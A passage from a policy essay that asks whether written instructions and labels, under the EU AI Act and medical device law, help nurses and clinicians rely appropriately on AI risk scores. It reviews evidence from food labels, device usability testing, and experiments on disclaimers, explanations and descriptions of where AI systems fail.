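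Calorie counts on menus are simple, and customers see them just as they order. Bollinger and colleagues, whom Bubb cites, found that posting calories at Starbucks reduced average calories per purchase by 6%. Customers did not get significantly better at knowing how many calories their food contained, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition when describing what mattered to their choice. The label may therefore have worked mainly as a reminder.

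Pictures on cigarette packets may have had a larger effect. Bubb also cites Huang and colleagues, who estimated that Canada's graphic warnings reduced the share of people who smoke by 12.1% to 19.6%.

These successes are less helpful to the nurse than they seem. Public health officials want nearly everyone to smoke less, so a frightening picture can push all smokers in the same direction. But a nurse has to act on some alerts and reject others, and a warning that only made nurses more suspicious would lead them to reject correct alerts too.

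Bubb analysed a survey in which smokers estimated how many smokers out of 100 would die of a smoking-related illness. The right answer was about 50, and only 41.5% of them guessed too low. A picture that raised everybody's estimate would make those people more accurate and the other 58.5% less accurate. A plain statistic could in principle correct both groups, but people would have to read it. AI providers face the same choice, and their duty to enable deployers to interpret outputs suggests that they should use the statistic.

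### Disclosure that few people read

A label can be useful even if most buyers ignore it. A food company that has to print the salt content on its packets may reduce the salt to avoid an embarrassing number, and a journalist can compare brands for everyone else. In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, legal studies professor Eric Orts argues that having to report information can make a company review its own practices. He gives the examples of energy labels, fuel economy figures and greenhouse gas reports.

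Orts does not measure how much any of these examples changed what companies did, so they make an effect plausible but do not show how large it is. Other examples are weaker, such as the tax return, which is a mandatory disclosure but informs the government and does not help anyone choose a product.

Some economists argue that if a minority of buyers read the terms and avoid bad ones, a seller in a competitive market may improve the terms for everybody. Bakos and colleagues tested this theory and found that only one or two in every 1,000 software shoppers looked at the terms, and most of those barely read them. With so few readers, software companies have little reason to improve their terms.

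The theory is more promising for AI systems sold to hospitals. If a provider has 40 hospitals as customers, one hospital with a careful purchasing committee makes up 2.5% of them, more than ten times the share of software shoppers who opened a licence. Losing that hospital would hurt the provider, so the committee could press for changes by refusing to buy until the provider relabelled the score on the screen. Nurses at the other 39 hospitals would then benefit without reading any documentation.

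When one hospital gets a fault fixed, the others benefit only if they have the same fault, such as a misleading screen or a missing figure. A hospital cannot find out how often alerts are right on another hospital's wards. The provider may also respond to criticism by only adding another warning to the manual.

Writing the document may itself have some value. A provider that has to report results for older patients may discover that it never tested the system on enough of them. That discovery would help patients even if no hospital read the document, but only if the provider then ran the tests instead of writing a vague sentence about limited data.

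### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Food labels can guide behaviour more easily than instructions for an AI system can. A given muffin has the same number of calories in every café, whereas the share of an AI system's alerts that are correct varies from hospital to hospital. Most warning labels also call for one action, such as wearing gloves, while the right response to an alert depends on the patient, the time of night and what the doctor already knows.

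The drug studies are closer in this respect. Doctors who prescribed cisapride had to check each patient's illnesses and other medicines against a list, and those who prescribed troglitazone had to order tests they might otherwise have skipped. In both cases the warnings achieved much less than regulators wanted. Two drugs from the 1990s are not enough to predict how doctors will treat AI instructions, but they show that training and professional responsibility do not guarantee that people follow a document.

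However, consumer studies probably underestimate how much deployers will read. Consumers have no legal duty to read a software licence before clicking "I agree", but Article 26 will require a hospital to follow the instructions for its AI system, and the hospital can pay somebody to study them. That person can turn an instruction from the manual into a rule for the whole ward, whereas the doctors who prescribed cisapride mostly had to remember the warning themselves.

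This advantage shrinks as documents accumulate, the problem Ben-Shahar and Schneider found with mortgages. A hospital with 20 AI systems and 40 pages of instructions for each would have 800 pages to read, besides the manuals for its other equipment. A specialist could read them in a week or two, but few nurses would have time to read even the pages on the systems they use.

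## What do medical device instructions show?

For decades, European law has required manufacturers to supply instructions with medical devices. The ward's risk score will probably count as a medical device itself, so these instructions are the closest existing comparison for those that Article 13 of the AI Act will require. But device law treats written information as the weakest of several safeguards and requires manufacturers to use the others first.

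### Design first, information last

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, ranks the ways of dealing with a risk. Section 4 of its Annex I gives manufacturers this order of priority:

1. eliminate or reduce the risk as far as possible through safe design and manufacture;
2. where appropriate, add protection, such as alarms, against risks they cannot eliminate;
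3. provide information for safety, such as warnings, and where appropriate train users.

A nurse might connect a feeding tube to a drip by mistake. The manufacturer can prevent this by shaping the two connectors so that they don't fit together, which works even if the nurse is tired and has never seen the manual. Article 9(5) of the AI Act similarly puts reducing risk through design ahead of providing information to deployers.

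Section 5 of the annex covers use error, the mistakes people make when operating a device. Manufacturers must reduce risks that come from the device's ergonomics and the place where people will use it, and must consider the intended users' knowledge, experience and training. A manufacturer that expects nurses to misread 0.7 as a probability therefore cannot dismiss the mistake as the nurses' fault.

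The Regulation does not require instructions for devices in its two lowest risk classes if people can use them safely without any, so good design can sometimes make a manual unnecessary. A score that guides urgent treatment would probably belong to a higher class and need instructions, however clear its screen was.

Where instructions are compulsory, manufacturers must write them in terms the intended user readily understands. The instructions must cover the device's intended purpose, its performance, the remaining risks and any special training users need. They must also explain how to check that the device is properly installed and ready to work, and ask users to report serious incidents to the manufacturer and the authorities. Several of these items refer users to something outside the document, such as a course, a check or a reporting system.

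### Can information reduce a risk?

Device manufacturers keep a file in which they estimate how likely each harm is and how serious it would be. Most follow ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Suppose a manufacturer estimates that nurses will misread a device's score in 1 of 100 cases, then adds a warning to the manual and lowers the estimate to 1 in 1,000. The file now shows a safer device, though nobody has checked whether the warning changes how nurses read the score.

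In 2012, the European edition of ISO 14971 gained annexes that ruled out this kind of entry. The annexes listed the points on which the standard differed from the device laws of the time. Those laws already required manufacturers to tell users about any remaining risks. According to the annexes, giving users this information did not reduce the risk any further, and manufacturers should not claim a reduction for it.

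Manufacturers had a good objection to giving instructions no credit for safety. Telling a surgeon that 1 in 200 implants breaks doesn't make the implant stronger, but telling a nurse to remove the air from a tube before connecting it to a patient can prevent a death. Many devices would be useless or dangerous without their instructions.

The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 and its companion guide resolve most of this by separating two kinds of information. Information for safety tells users what to do or avoid, and it counts as a risk control measure. Disclosure of residual risk describes the remaining danger so that users can decide whether to accept it. The European version of this edition dropped the earlier ban. The Medical Device Regulation also fits the distinction, because it lists information for safety among the control measures and separately requires manufacturers to inform users of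 residual risks.

The 2012 drafters went too far, but their concern about untested warnings was reasonable. ISO 14971 addresses it differently, by requiring manufacturers to verify that each control measure is effective. A manufacturer that claims that a sentence in the manual reduces risk tenfold should therefore have evidence for it.

Instructions for the ward's score would contain both kinds of information. "Do not read 0.7 as a 70 per cent probability" is information for safety, and a manufacturer can test whether it prevents that misreading. "Most alerts are false in hospitals where few patients deteriorate" discloses a residual risk. The nurse may understand this disclosure and still not know which of tonight's alerts are false.

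### Testing the instructions on users

Device manufacturers usually get their evidence from usability tests. The international usability standard, IEC 62366-1, applies to the instructions as well as the device. A manufacturer that relies on information to control a risk must establish that the intended users can perceive the information, understand it and use the device correctly with its help. Article 13 of the AI Act has no such requirement.

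The US FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors describes the final test before a device goes on sale. At least 15 people from each distinct group of users carry out the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm. If nurses and patients will use a device differently, for example, the manufacturer needs at least 15 of each. Participants work in realistic conditions, with the final labelling and the same amount of training that customers will receive. The people running the test watch without helping, then ask about any mistakes or near misses.

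Such a test is good at finding common problems but can easily miss rarer ones. If each of n testers independently has the same chance p of making a certain mistake, the chance that none of them makes it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of users who would make the mistake | Chance that none of 15 testers makes it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 1% | 86% |

Almost half of such tests would therefore miss a mistake that one nurse in 20 makes. Participants also know that someone is watching, which probably makes them more careful than they would be on a night shift.

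Even so, the method would suit AI instructions well. A provider could give 15 nurses the manual, wait a few days, then show them a screen with a score of 0.7 and ask what it means and what they would do. If five called it a probability, the provider would know before the first sale that the sentence on page 12 had not made the score's meaning clear. The test would take a few days of work and require no access to the model's internals.

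### Specialists assembling a liver machine

*Designing for Knowledge Generalization in Medical Device Instructions Among Health Care Professionals* (Xia, Opie and colleagues, 2026) examines how specialists use the instructions for the HepatiCan, a prototype machine that temporarily takes over the work of a failing liver. It does this by circulating the patient's blood through three circuits of tubing, which staff have to assemble first. The six participants had never assembled the machine, but most worked with similar equipment, such as dialysis machines. Four gave interviews about how they normally use manuals. Five read the instructions and commented on them while watching videos of each step. Four then assembled the machine, taking about two hours on average.

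Participants' opinions of the instructions changed when they had to follow them. The manual explained in full how to join the connectors each time two tubes met. When participants only read the manual, they generally appreciated this detail, and two thought it would help less experienced colleagues. When they used the machine, they generally agreed that professionals did not need it. Three participants often completed an action before finding the paragraph that explained how to do it. Many assumed that a passage was repetitive and skipped to the next step, which sometimes led to errors or made them miss other important steps.

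Surveys that ask people whether a manual is clear, such as the one of Swedish midwives, may therefore give too favourable a picture.

Expertise also led one specialist to add a step that the manual did not recommend. The specialist closed all the clamps on the tubing because their own institution did this with dialysis machines to keep air out. The extra step did no harm here, but habits from one device can be wrong for another. Similarly, a nurse who has used a different hospital's risk score may assume that a new score means the same thing.

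In the interviews, three participants described the manual as something to learn from until they no longer needed it. One said that trainees should repeat the procedure until it became "muscle memory". Two had seen colleagues ignore manuals from the start, and one of them had written a quick reference guide because people tended not to read the full version. Ceasing to use the manual is sensible when the procedure stays the same, but a provider can update an AI system overnight, and staff who no longer open the manual will not see the updated instructions.

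The participants relied heavily on pictures. Three of them worked mainly from the images and used the text to check what they had done. Xia and colleagues recommend illustrations with details in an appendix, and clear cues that separate new information from common knowledge. The advice on cues would apply easily to a risk score. Its instructions could begin with the one or two facts that an experienced nurse would not expect. Pictures would be less useful, because a photograph cannot show how far to trust an alert in the way it can show where a tube goes.

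Six participants are too few to estimate how often professionals skip steps. The project's leader had invited them, and one was a cryobiology graduate with less practical experience of such machines. Developers answered questions during the assembly, so participants had less reason to search the manual than they would have alone. The study is useful for showing how skilled people come to miss things, and its explanation agrees with Carroll and Rosson's older work on users who would rather act than read.

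### Instructions that people could not follow

Tack, Vita and colleagues (2022), in *Field Experiences with Handheld Diagnostic Devices to Triage Children under Five*, describe a different problem at Kisantu hospital in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Six nurses and two doctors used a thermometer, an oximeter (which measures oxygen in the blood), and meters for blood sugar and haemoglobin. The instructions for all four devices were readable at primary school level.

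The instructions required staff to wash the child's hands with soap and water before taking blood, but the triage room had no running water. Sugar left on a child's finger then probably caused a falsely high blood sugar reading. The text was correct and easy to understand, but it included no alternative for a room without a tap. A hospital whose laboratory closes at night could have the same trouble with an instruction to enter fresh blood results before using a risk score.

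Other gaps were easier to prevent. The oximeter and its sensor had separate manuals, so no single document covered the whole measurement. The thermometer's pictures left out the hardest step, lining up the probe with the ear canal. One translation gave the shelf life of a test fluid as 14 days after opening instead of 31. All four manuals had a key to their symbols, yet the staff did poorly when the researchers asked them to write down what the symbols meant.

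Manufacturer support was uneven. When blue dots appeared in the haemoglobin meter's sample holders, the company replied at once but asked for a detailed report, including patients' diagnoses and treatment. The correspondence focused on liability and possible user errors. The company took six months to explain that the dots were harmless dried reagent. Tack and colleagues collected the experiences of eight people and did not measure error rates, but their examples show how much a hospital may have to work out for itself even when the manual is correct.

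Larger datasets contain little information about the effect of instructions. In 2010, the FDA said it had received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps over five years. These pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs, come with manuals, and hospitals train nurses to use them. The agency accepted that user error might explain some events, but attributed many to design and engineering faults, including confusing screens that led users to make mistakes. The reports do not show how many of those users had read the manual or whether a better one would have helped, so nobody can reliably estimate the share of device errors that instructions cause or prevent.

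### One device under two laws

When Article 13 starts to apply to medical devices in August 2028, the risk score will have to satisfy the AI Act as well as device law. The main official guidance on combining the two is the *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025) from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which EU member states work together on device rules. The guidance is not legally binding, but the AI Act's own board of member states also endorsed it. The FAQ treats the manufacturer in device law as the provider in the AI Act.

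The guidance distinguishes the deployer from the user. Device law defines a user as any health professional or lay person who uses a device, so when a nurse uses a hospital's device, the nurse is the user and the hospital is the deployer. Device law therefore requires instructions that the nurse can readily understand, whereas Article 13 requires instructions that are comprehensible to the hospital.

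This difference partly fills a gap in the AI Act. A provider might argue that it has satisfied Article 13 with a text that the hospital's data specialists understand, but the same text would fail under device law if the nurses, its intended users, could not follow it. An employer buying a CV filter has no such second law to rely on. However, device law lets the manufacturer supply a single set of instructions if several devices go to one place and the purchaser agrees, so each nurse may not get a copy.

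The guidance mostly supports the design reading of Article 13 on whether instructions are enough. The MDCG says manufacturers must ensure that deployers can understand the AI's logic, limitations and behaviour, including through "interpretation tools, and user interfaces" that make outputs meaningful. It also applies the order of risk measures to human oversight, with safety information last. But one sentence allows manufacturers to use either the instructions or the user interface to explain how software contributes to a device's performance, which leaves some room for the other reading.

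The guidance also warns that not every design measure is an improvement. For example, a button that lets a doctor interrupt a highly autonomous surgical robot at a critical moment could endanger the patient. Manufacturers also have to assess the risks that an oversight measure creates.

The two laws may not stay combined in this way. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a law firm's note on the May 2026 agreement to amend the AI Act, explains that industry associations wanted manufacturers to deal only with device law, but lawmakers refused. In December 2025, the European Commission had proposed a separate reform of device law that would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament is due to vote on this reform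 in December 2026. If it passes in that form, the older order of design, protection and information will matter even more for medical AI.

### US rules on labels and health software

The FDA accepts labelling as a way of controlling risk but recommends changing the design where possible. Its 2016 guidance gives practical reasons: users have to remember the information or look it up, the document may not be there when they need it, and what they learn in training fades. The agency also counts labelling as part of the user interface, so manufacturers should test the words and the screen together. In a January 2025 draft on devices that use AI, the FDA suggested a model card as one way of presenting the main facts about a model.

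US law gives information a larger role, because it can determine whether the FDA regulates software at all. Under a 2016 statute, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely mainly on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption. In 2022 guidance, the FDA also interpreted the exemption as excluding tools for urgent decisions, because professionals may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026. Its earlier reasoning is still relevant to the nurse, since an explanation that is sufficient when there is time to read it may be useless in an emergency.

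A different agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), introduced the American rule that most resembled Article 13. ONC certifies software for electronic health records, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some programmes of Medicare, the federal health insurer. In January 2024, ONC (2024) revised its certification rules for software that supports clinical decisions. From January 2025, developers that supplied a predictive tool with certified software had to make 31 facts about it available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, lists the main subjects of these facts, including the tool's funding, intended patients, training data, known risks, validation and performance. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

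The requirement is about to end. In December 2025, the agency proposed removing what it called the AI model card. *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, attributes this to a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the agency scaled back its plans in the final rule of 26 October 2026, which removes 14. The final rule still removes the model card requirement, as Pennic (2026) confirms in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

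ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect 60 days after publication, with some parts starting on 1 January 2027. The agency scheduled publication for 28 October, so the requirement is still in force in early December 2026 but will end within weeks. Developers may keep publishing the information, and hospitals can still ask for it in their contracts.

The repeal is weak evidence against documentation. The requirement had applied for less than a year when the agency proposed to end it, which left little time to show a benefit to patients. The agency objected that nobody had demonstrated the cards' usefulness, but it did not find them useless. Defenders of documentation cannot cite the American cards as a success either.

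### Documents with help around them

Medical devices can't show that documentation works alone, because regulators have never let manufacturers rely on it alone. When a nurse uses an infusion pump correctly, the reason may be the shape of a connector, an alarm, a training day, a colleague or the manual. Manufacturers must also study incidents after sale and change their safety measures when necessary, so today's instructions may contain lessons from years of mistakes. A provider that gives a hospital a new AI system with accurate documentation therefore cannot expect the documentation alone to achieve the same results.

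The failures are somewhat more informative. If specialists skip steps in a manual while its developers are in the room, staff who receive only the manual will probably skip some too, though people may read more carefully when they have nobody to ask. This inference applies better to following an AI system's operating steps than to interpreting its output, because the HepatiCan participants were joining tubes and did not have to decide how far to trust a number.

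Device law still requires instructions for most equipment, with good reason. A connector can prevent a wrong connection, but a doctor cannot learn from it which patients the manufacturer left out of its tests. Instructions also remain available after training ends.

To make the manufacturers' instructions usable at Kisantu hospital, the lead researcher turned them into local procedures in French, used these to train the staff, and supervised the staff on site for six weeks and remotely afterwards. Most of the staff's early trouble with blood samples arose despite that help. A hospital that buys an AI system with only a manual would have to find someone to do the same work, and that person would know only what the manual contains.

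## Does written information improve decisions made with AI?

Even if the instructions reach the ward and the nurse reads and understands them, they are useful only if the nurse then makes better decisions about patients. Researchers have studied this by giving people different information about an AI system and counting how often they follow its advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

### Appropriate reliance

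Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. People can fail at this through overreliance, which is accepting a wrong output, or underreliance, which is rejecting a correct one.

Take an invented example in which a system gives a nurse 100 alerts, 50 of them correct.

| | Correct alerts accepted (of 50) | Wrong alerts accepted (of 50) | Right decisions (of 100) |
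|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| General warning | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Specific warning | 40 | 15 | 75 |

A general warning, such as "this system can make mistakes", makes a nurse more suspicious of every alert. The nurse rejects ten more wrong alerts but also ten more correct ones, so the number of right decisions stays the same, and ten more patients who need a doctor do not get one. A specific warning, such as that most alerts about dialysis patients are wrong, helps the nurse reject wrong alerts and accept correct ones.

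More trust is no better as a goal, because a nurse who trusts the system more will probably accept more of both the correct and the incorrect alerts. That helps if the system is usually right. If 95 of the 100 alerts were correct, a nurse who accepted them all would make 95 right decisions but would not know which five were wrong.

Asking people how much they trust a system cannot show whether a document has helped them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. Someone may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or depend on a system they distrust because they have no choice. In 20 of the experiments, participants answered alone before seeing the AI's advice, so researchers could tell who had followed the advice and who had already agreed with it.

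### Telling people where a system fails

The best evidence for written information comes from an experiment on short descriptions of an AI system's weak spots. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 online workers in the United States to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or name birds. For each task, one group worked alone, a second saw the AI's answers, and a third saw both the answers and the descriptions.

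Everyone judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items from one weak spot, and one of five from another. Beside each item from a weak spot, the third group saw a sentence such as one saying that the AI was 20% accurate on that type of item. The table compares this group with the people who worked alone.

| Task | The AI's weak spots | Change in accuracy with AI and descriptions |
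|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Up about 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 22) |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant change |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Up about 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0 to 16) |

Seeing the AI's answers without descriptions did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy in any task. However, people who also saw descriptions did not do significantly better overall than people who saw only the answers, so the experiment does not establish how much the descriptions added. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

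The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, because they trusted an AI that was usually wrong. People who also saw a one-sentence description did about as well as those working alone. Across the whole bird task, people with descriptions did better than either the AI alone or people working alone.

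The fake reviews show that knowing about a weakness may not be enough. For reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the AI was right one time in five. With only two possible answers, always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer would have been right four times in five. Yet the descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy on these reviews, and most of the overall gain came from ordinary ones. Cabrera and colleagues think participants may not have known whether to override the AI, which is another reason for a warning to state what to do.

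In the satellite task, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time and could spot the AI's mistakes without help. A specialist may similarly gain little from a warning that a newcomer needs.

The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. A survey of these attitudes would therefore not have shown the improvement on the woodpeckers.

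The descriptions were short, correct about the AI's weak spots, and on the screen at the moment of decision. A provider can put the same sentences in a manual, but then the nurse has to remember them and recognise the cases they apply to. Participants in the experiment had to do neither, because the screen showed the descriptions when they applied. The result therefore supports combining written information with interface design more than it supports a manual. The AI's answers were also mock outputs with a fixed number of errors, and nothing serious depended on the participants' choices.

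In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review how people respond to inaccurate AI answers. They call such targeted information promising but say the evidence is limited. They say the descriptions improved reliance in all three tasks, which is more than the original results support. They also cite Steyvers and colleagues, who found that the gap between users' confidence and a language model's accuracy narrowed when the model's explanations matched its actual level of confidence. This suggests that specific information about reliability can help with language models too, although here the information was part of each answer.

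### General warnings

A standing disclaimer is much easier to write than a description of a system's weak spots, because the provider does not need to know when the system fails. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with two other ways of making people more careful. In the study, 400 online workers in the United States answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made sure that the advice was often wrong.

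One group saw a disclaimer beginning "Remember to verify this information" under every piece of advice. Another saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. A third saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it. The table shows how often people answering the logic questions switched to the advice when it differed from their first answer.

| | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
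|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed wrong advice as often as correct advice. Only the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly. The other two methods reduced overreliance. People also seemed to follow correct advice less often with these methods, but that decline was not statistically significant.

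The plain warning did better than many critics of disclaimers would expect, but the result is fragile. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars. On the logic questions, the improvement only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04), and with so many comparisons, one such result could be due to chance. None of the three methods significantly changed the share of final answers that were correct. Participants saw the disclaimer only four times, whereas a nurse might see it thousands of times, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

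A method can make people more cautious about advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In the jar experiment, when the advice left out the final estimate, the share of people who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved at all towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice correctly. On the logic questions, it rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they decided correctly. Highlighting made participants rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful, but did not make them significantly better at telling good advice from bad.

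The disclaimer changed behaviour on the logic questions, yet Blanchard and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. Two other studies in their review support that claim better. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students took its advice when reasoning about diagnoses. Spearing and colleagues found that discrediting AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims it had generated.

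A general warning may thus help a little in some tasks, but nothing in it tells the nurse which of tonight's scores to doubt.

### Explanations and sources

More detail can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details), and some with links to sources. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

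| What came with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of people's accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong. When people saw only Theta's answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

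Explanations increased agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Participants rated the justifications for correct and wrong answers equally, at 5.5 out of 7. The explanations therefore made Theta more persuasive without helping people see when it was wrong. How useful this extra agreement was depended on Theta's accuracy, and with a less accurate system it would have been harmful.

Sources were more useful because they increased agreement with correct answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not click. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

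Some explanations also contained contradictions. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and with 83% when it did not. This comparison is weaker than the others because only three explanations had contradictions, and the difference could be due to the particular questions they answered.

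Instructions often tell users to verify an output, but the experiment suggests that many people will not do so even when it takes one click. A risk score is also harder to check than a fact about Brazil, because the nurse can repeat a pulse measurement or call a doctor but cannot look up whether the patient will deteriorate tonight.

### Do clinicians do better?

Clinicians know more about their work than online volunteers know about satellite images or law school questions, and a mistake matters more to them. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies in which at least 30 health professionals used AI advice. It concluded that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

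In two studies, clinicians agreed with wrong recommendations less often than with correct ones, and two found that experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice. Even so, wrong advice usually made clinicians' decisions worse.

Of the 13 studies that measured whether explanations improved clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made clinicians do worse when the AI was wrong. Explanations of how a model reached a result can mislead even when they are technically correct, which may account for some of the failures.

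In one of the six studies with no effect, a 2023 randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from written cases. A biased model made their diagnoses less accurate, and explanations of its output did not undo the harm. The experiment is too old to show what AI systems can do now, but it is still useful evidence that showing clinicians the reasons for a wrong output may not protect them from it.

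In another experiment, neurosurgeons benefited from an AI's predictions but hardly at all from its explanations. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were 82.5% accurate on their own and 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction. Adding a picture that marked the important areas of the scan raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

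Some studies in Jackson and colleagues' review are more directly relevant to written instructions. One found that giving clinicians the AI's performance figures increased their trust in it. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to state such figures, but increased trust does not show that clinicians used the system better. Two other studies compared general explanations, which covered the model's structure and overall performance, with explanations of a particular output. Explanations of particular outputs led to better performance in one study and to more agreement with the AI in the other. A manual can provide only general explanations, unless the model is simple enough for the provider to print its rules.

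Jackson and colleagues found one study in which general knowledge of AI had no effect on clinicians' decisions and another in which it was associated with worse ones. Two studies are too few to show that such knowledge is useless, but they are a reason to doubt that a few pages on how machine learning works will make a doctor better at using it.

These results may not carry over to ordinary wards. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, 29 used images or video, and 12 used simulated AI. Only three involved language models, and the search ended in May 2025. Only one study tracked how people's use of an AI system changed over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on their performance. A nurse who uses the same risk score for months may learn when to doubt it, but people who read only a few cases in an experiment have little chance to. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment,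 participants in the review and bird tasks did learn this over 30 items.

### AI labels for patients

Labels that researchers have designed for patients are useful evidence because their contents have been varied one item at a time, although patients are affected persons and the labels are not Article 13 instructions. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 US patients pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Participants chose which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The table shows how many percentage points each item added to the chance that they would choose a device.

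| Information on the label | Trust | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High rather than low accuracy | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Oversight by a health care provider | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Benefit compared with usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| External rather than internal validation | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Proactive rather than reactive safety checks | No significant effect | No significant effect |

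The label probably helped some people make a better choice, since it is sensible to prefer the more accurate device. High accuracy raised willingness to use the device by 21.4 points among people who read health information well, but by only 7.7 points among those who found it harder. Participants rated 84% of the labels they saw as easy to understand, but this does not show that they could use the figures correctly.

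Patients paid little attention to external validation, which tests a system on people who weren't in the developer's data. Yet this is some of the best evidence of whether a device will work for new patients. Regulatory approval had a much larger effect on trust, though it is weaker evidence of how well a device will work for a particular patient.

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found similar preferences among 3,000 US adults. Participants imagined having a rash and chose from pairs of visits in which AI would diagnose it. They were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit when the AI performed better than a specialist than when it performed worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence added 18.4 points, and FDA approval added 11.1.

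Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous American medical centre, also added 11.1 points, but certification by the local hospital added only 7.8. A local check may be better evidence of how well the AI works on that hospital's patients, so people seem to have responded partly to reputation.

Telling participants that the training data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people did not significantly change how often they chose the visit, compared with telling them nothing about the data. They may have assumed that undisclosed data would be no better, or may not have realised that such data could make the AI less accurate for other people. If the second explanation is right, a provider should state the consequence, for example "this system misses more cases on dark skin", and support it with test results.

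Both experiments measured hypothetical choices, not whether people with a label made better decisions about a real AI output, such as whether to see a doctor after an alert. A label that makes people more willing to use a system helps them only if the system is good for them, and would harm them if the system were poor.

In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, an interview study with 18 heart patients, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) describe fostering trust as the ultimate goal of AI documentation, so that people adopt systems and use them effectively. They also warn against unwarranted trust. That warning is a better starting point for instructions, because a truthful manual for a system that performs badly on a particular ward should make the nurses there trust it less.

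### Which kinds of written information help?

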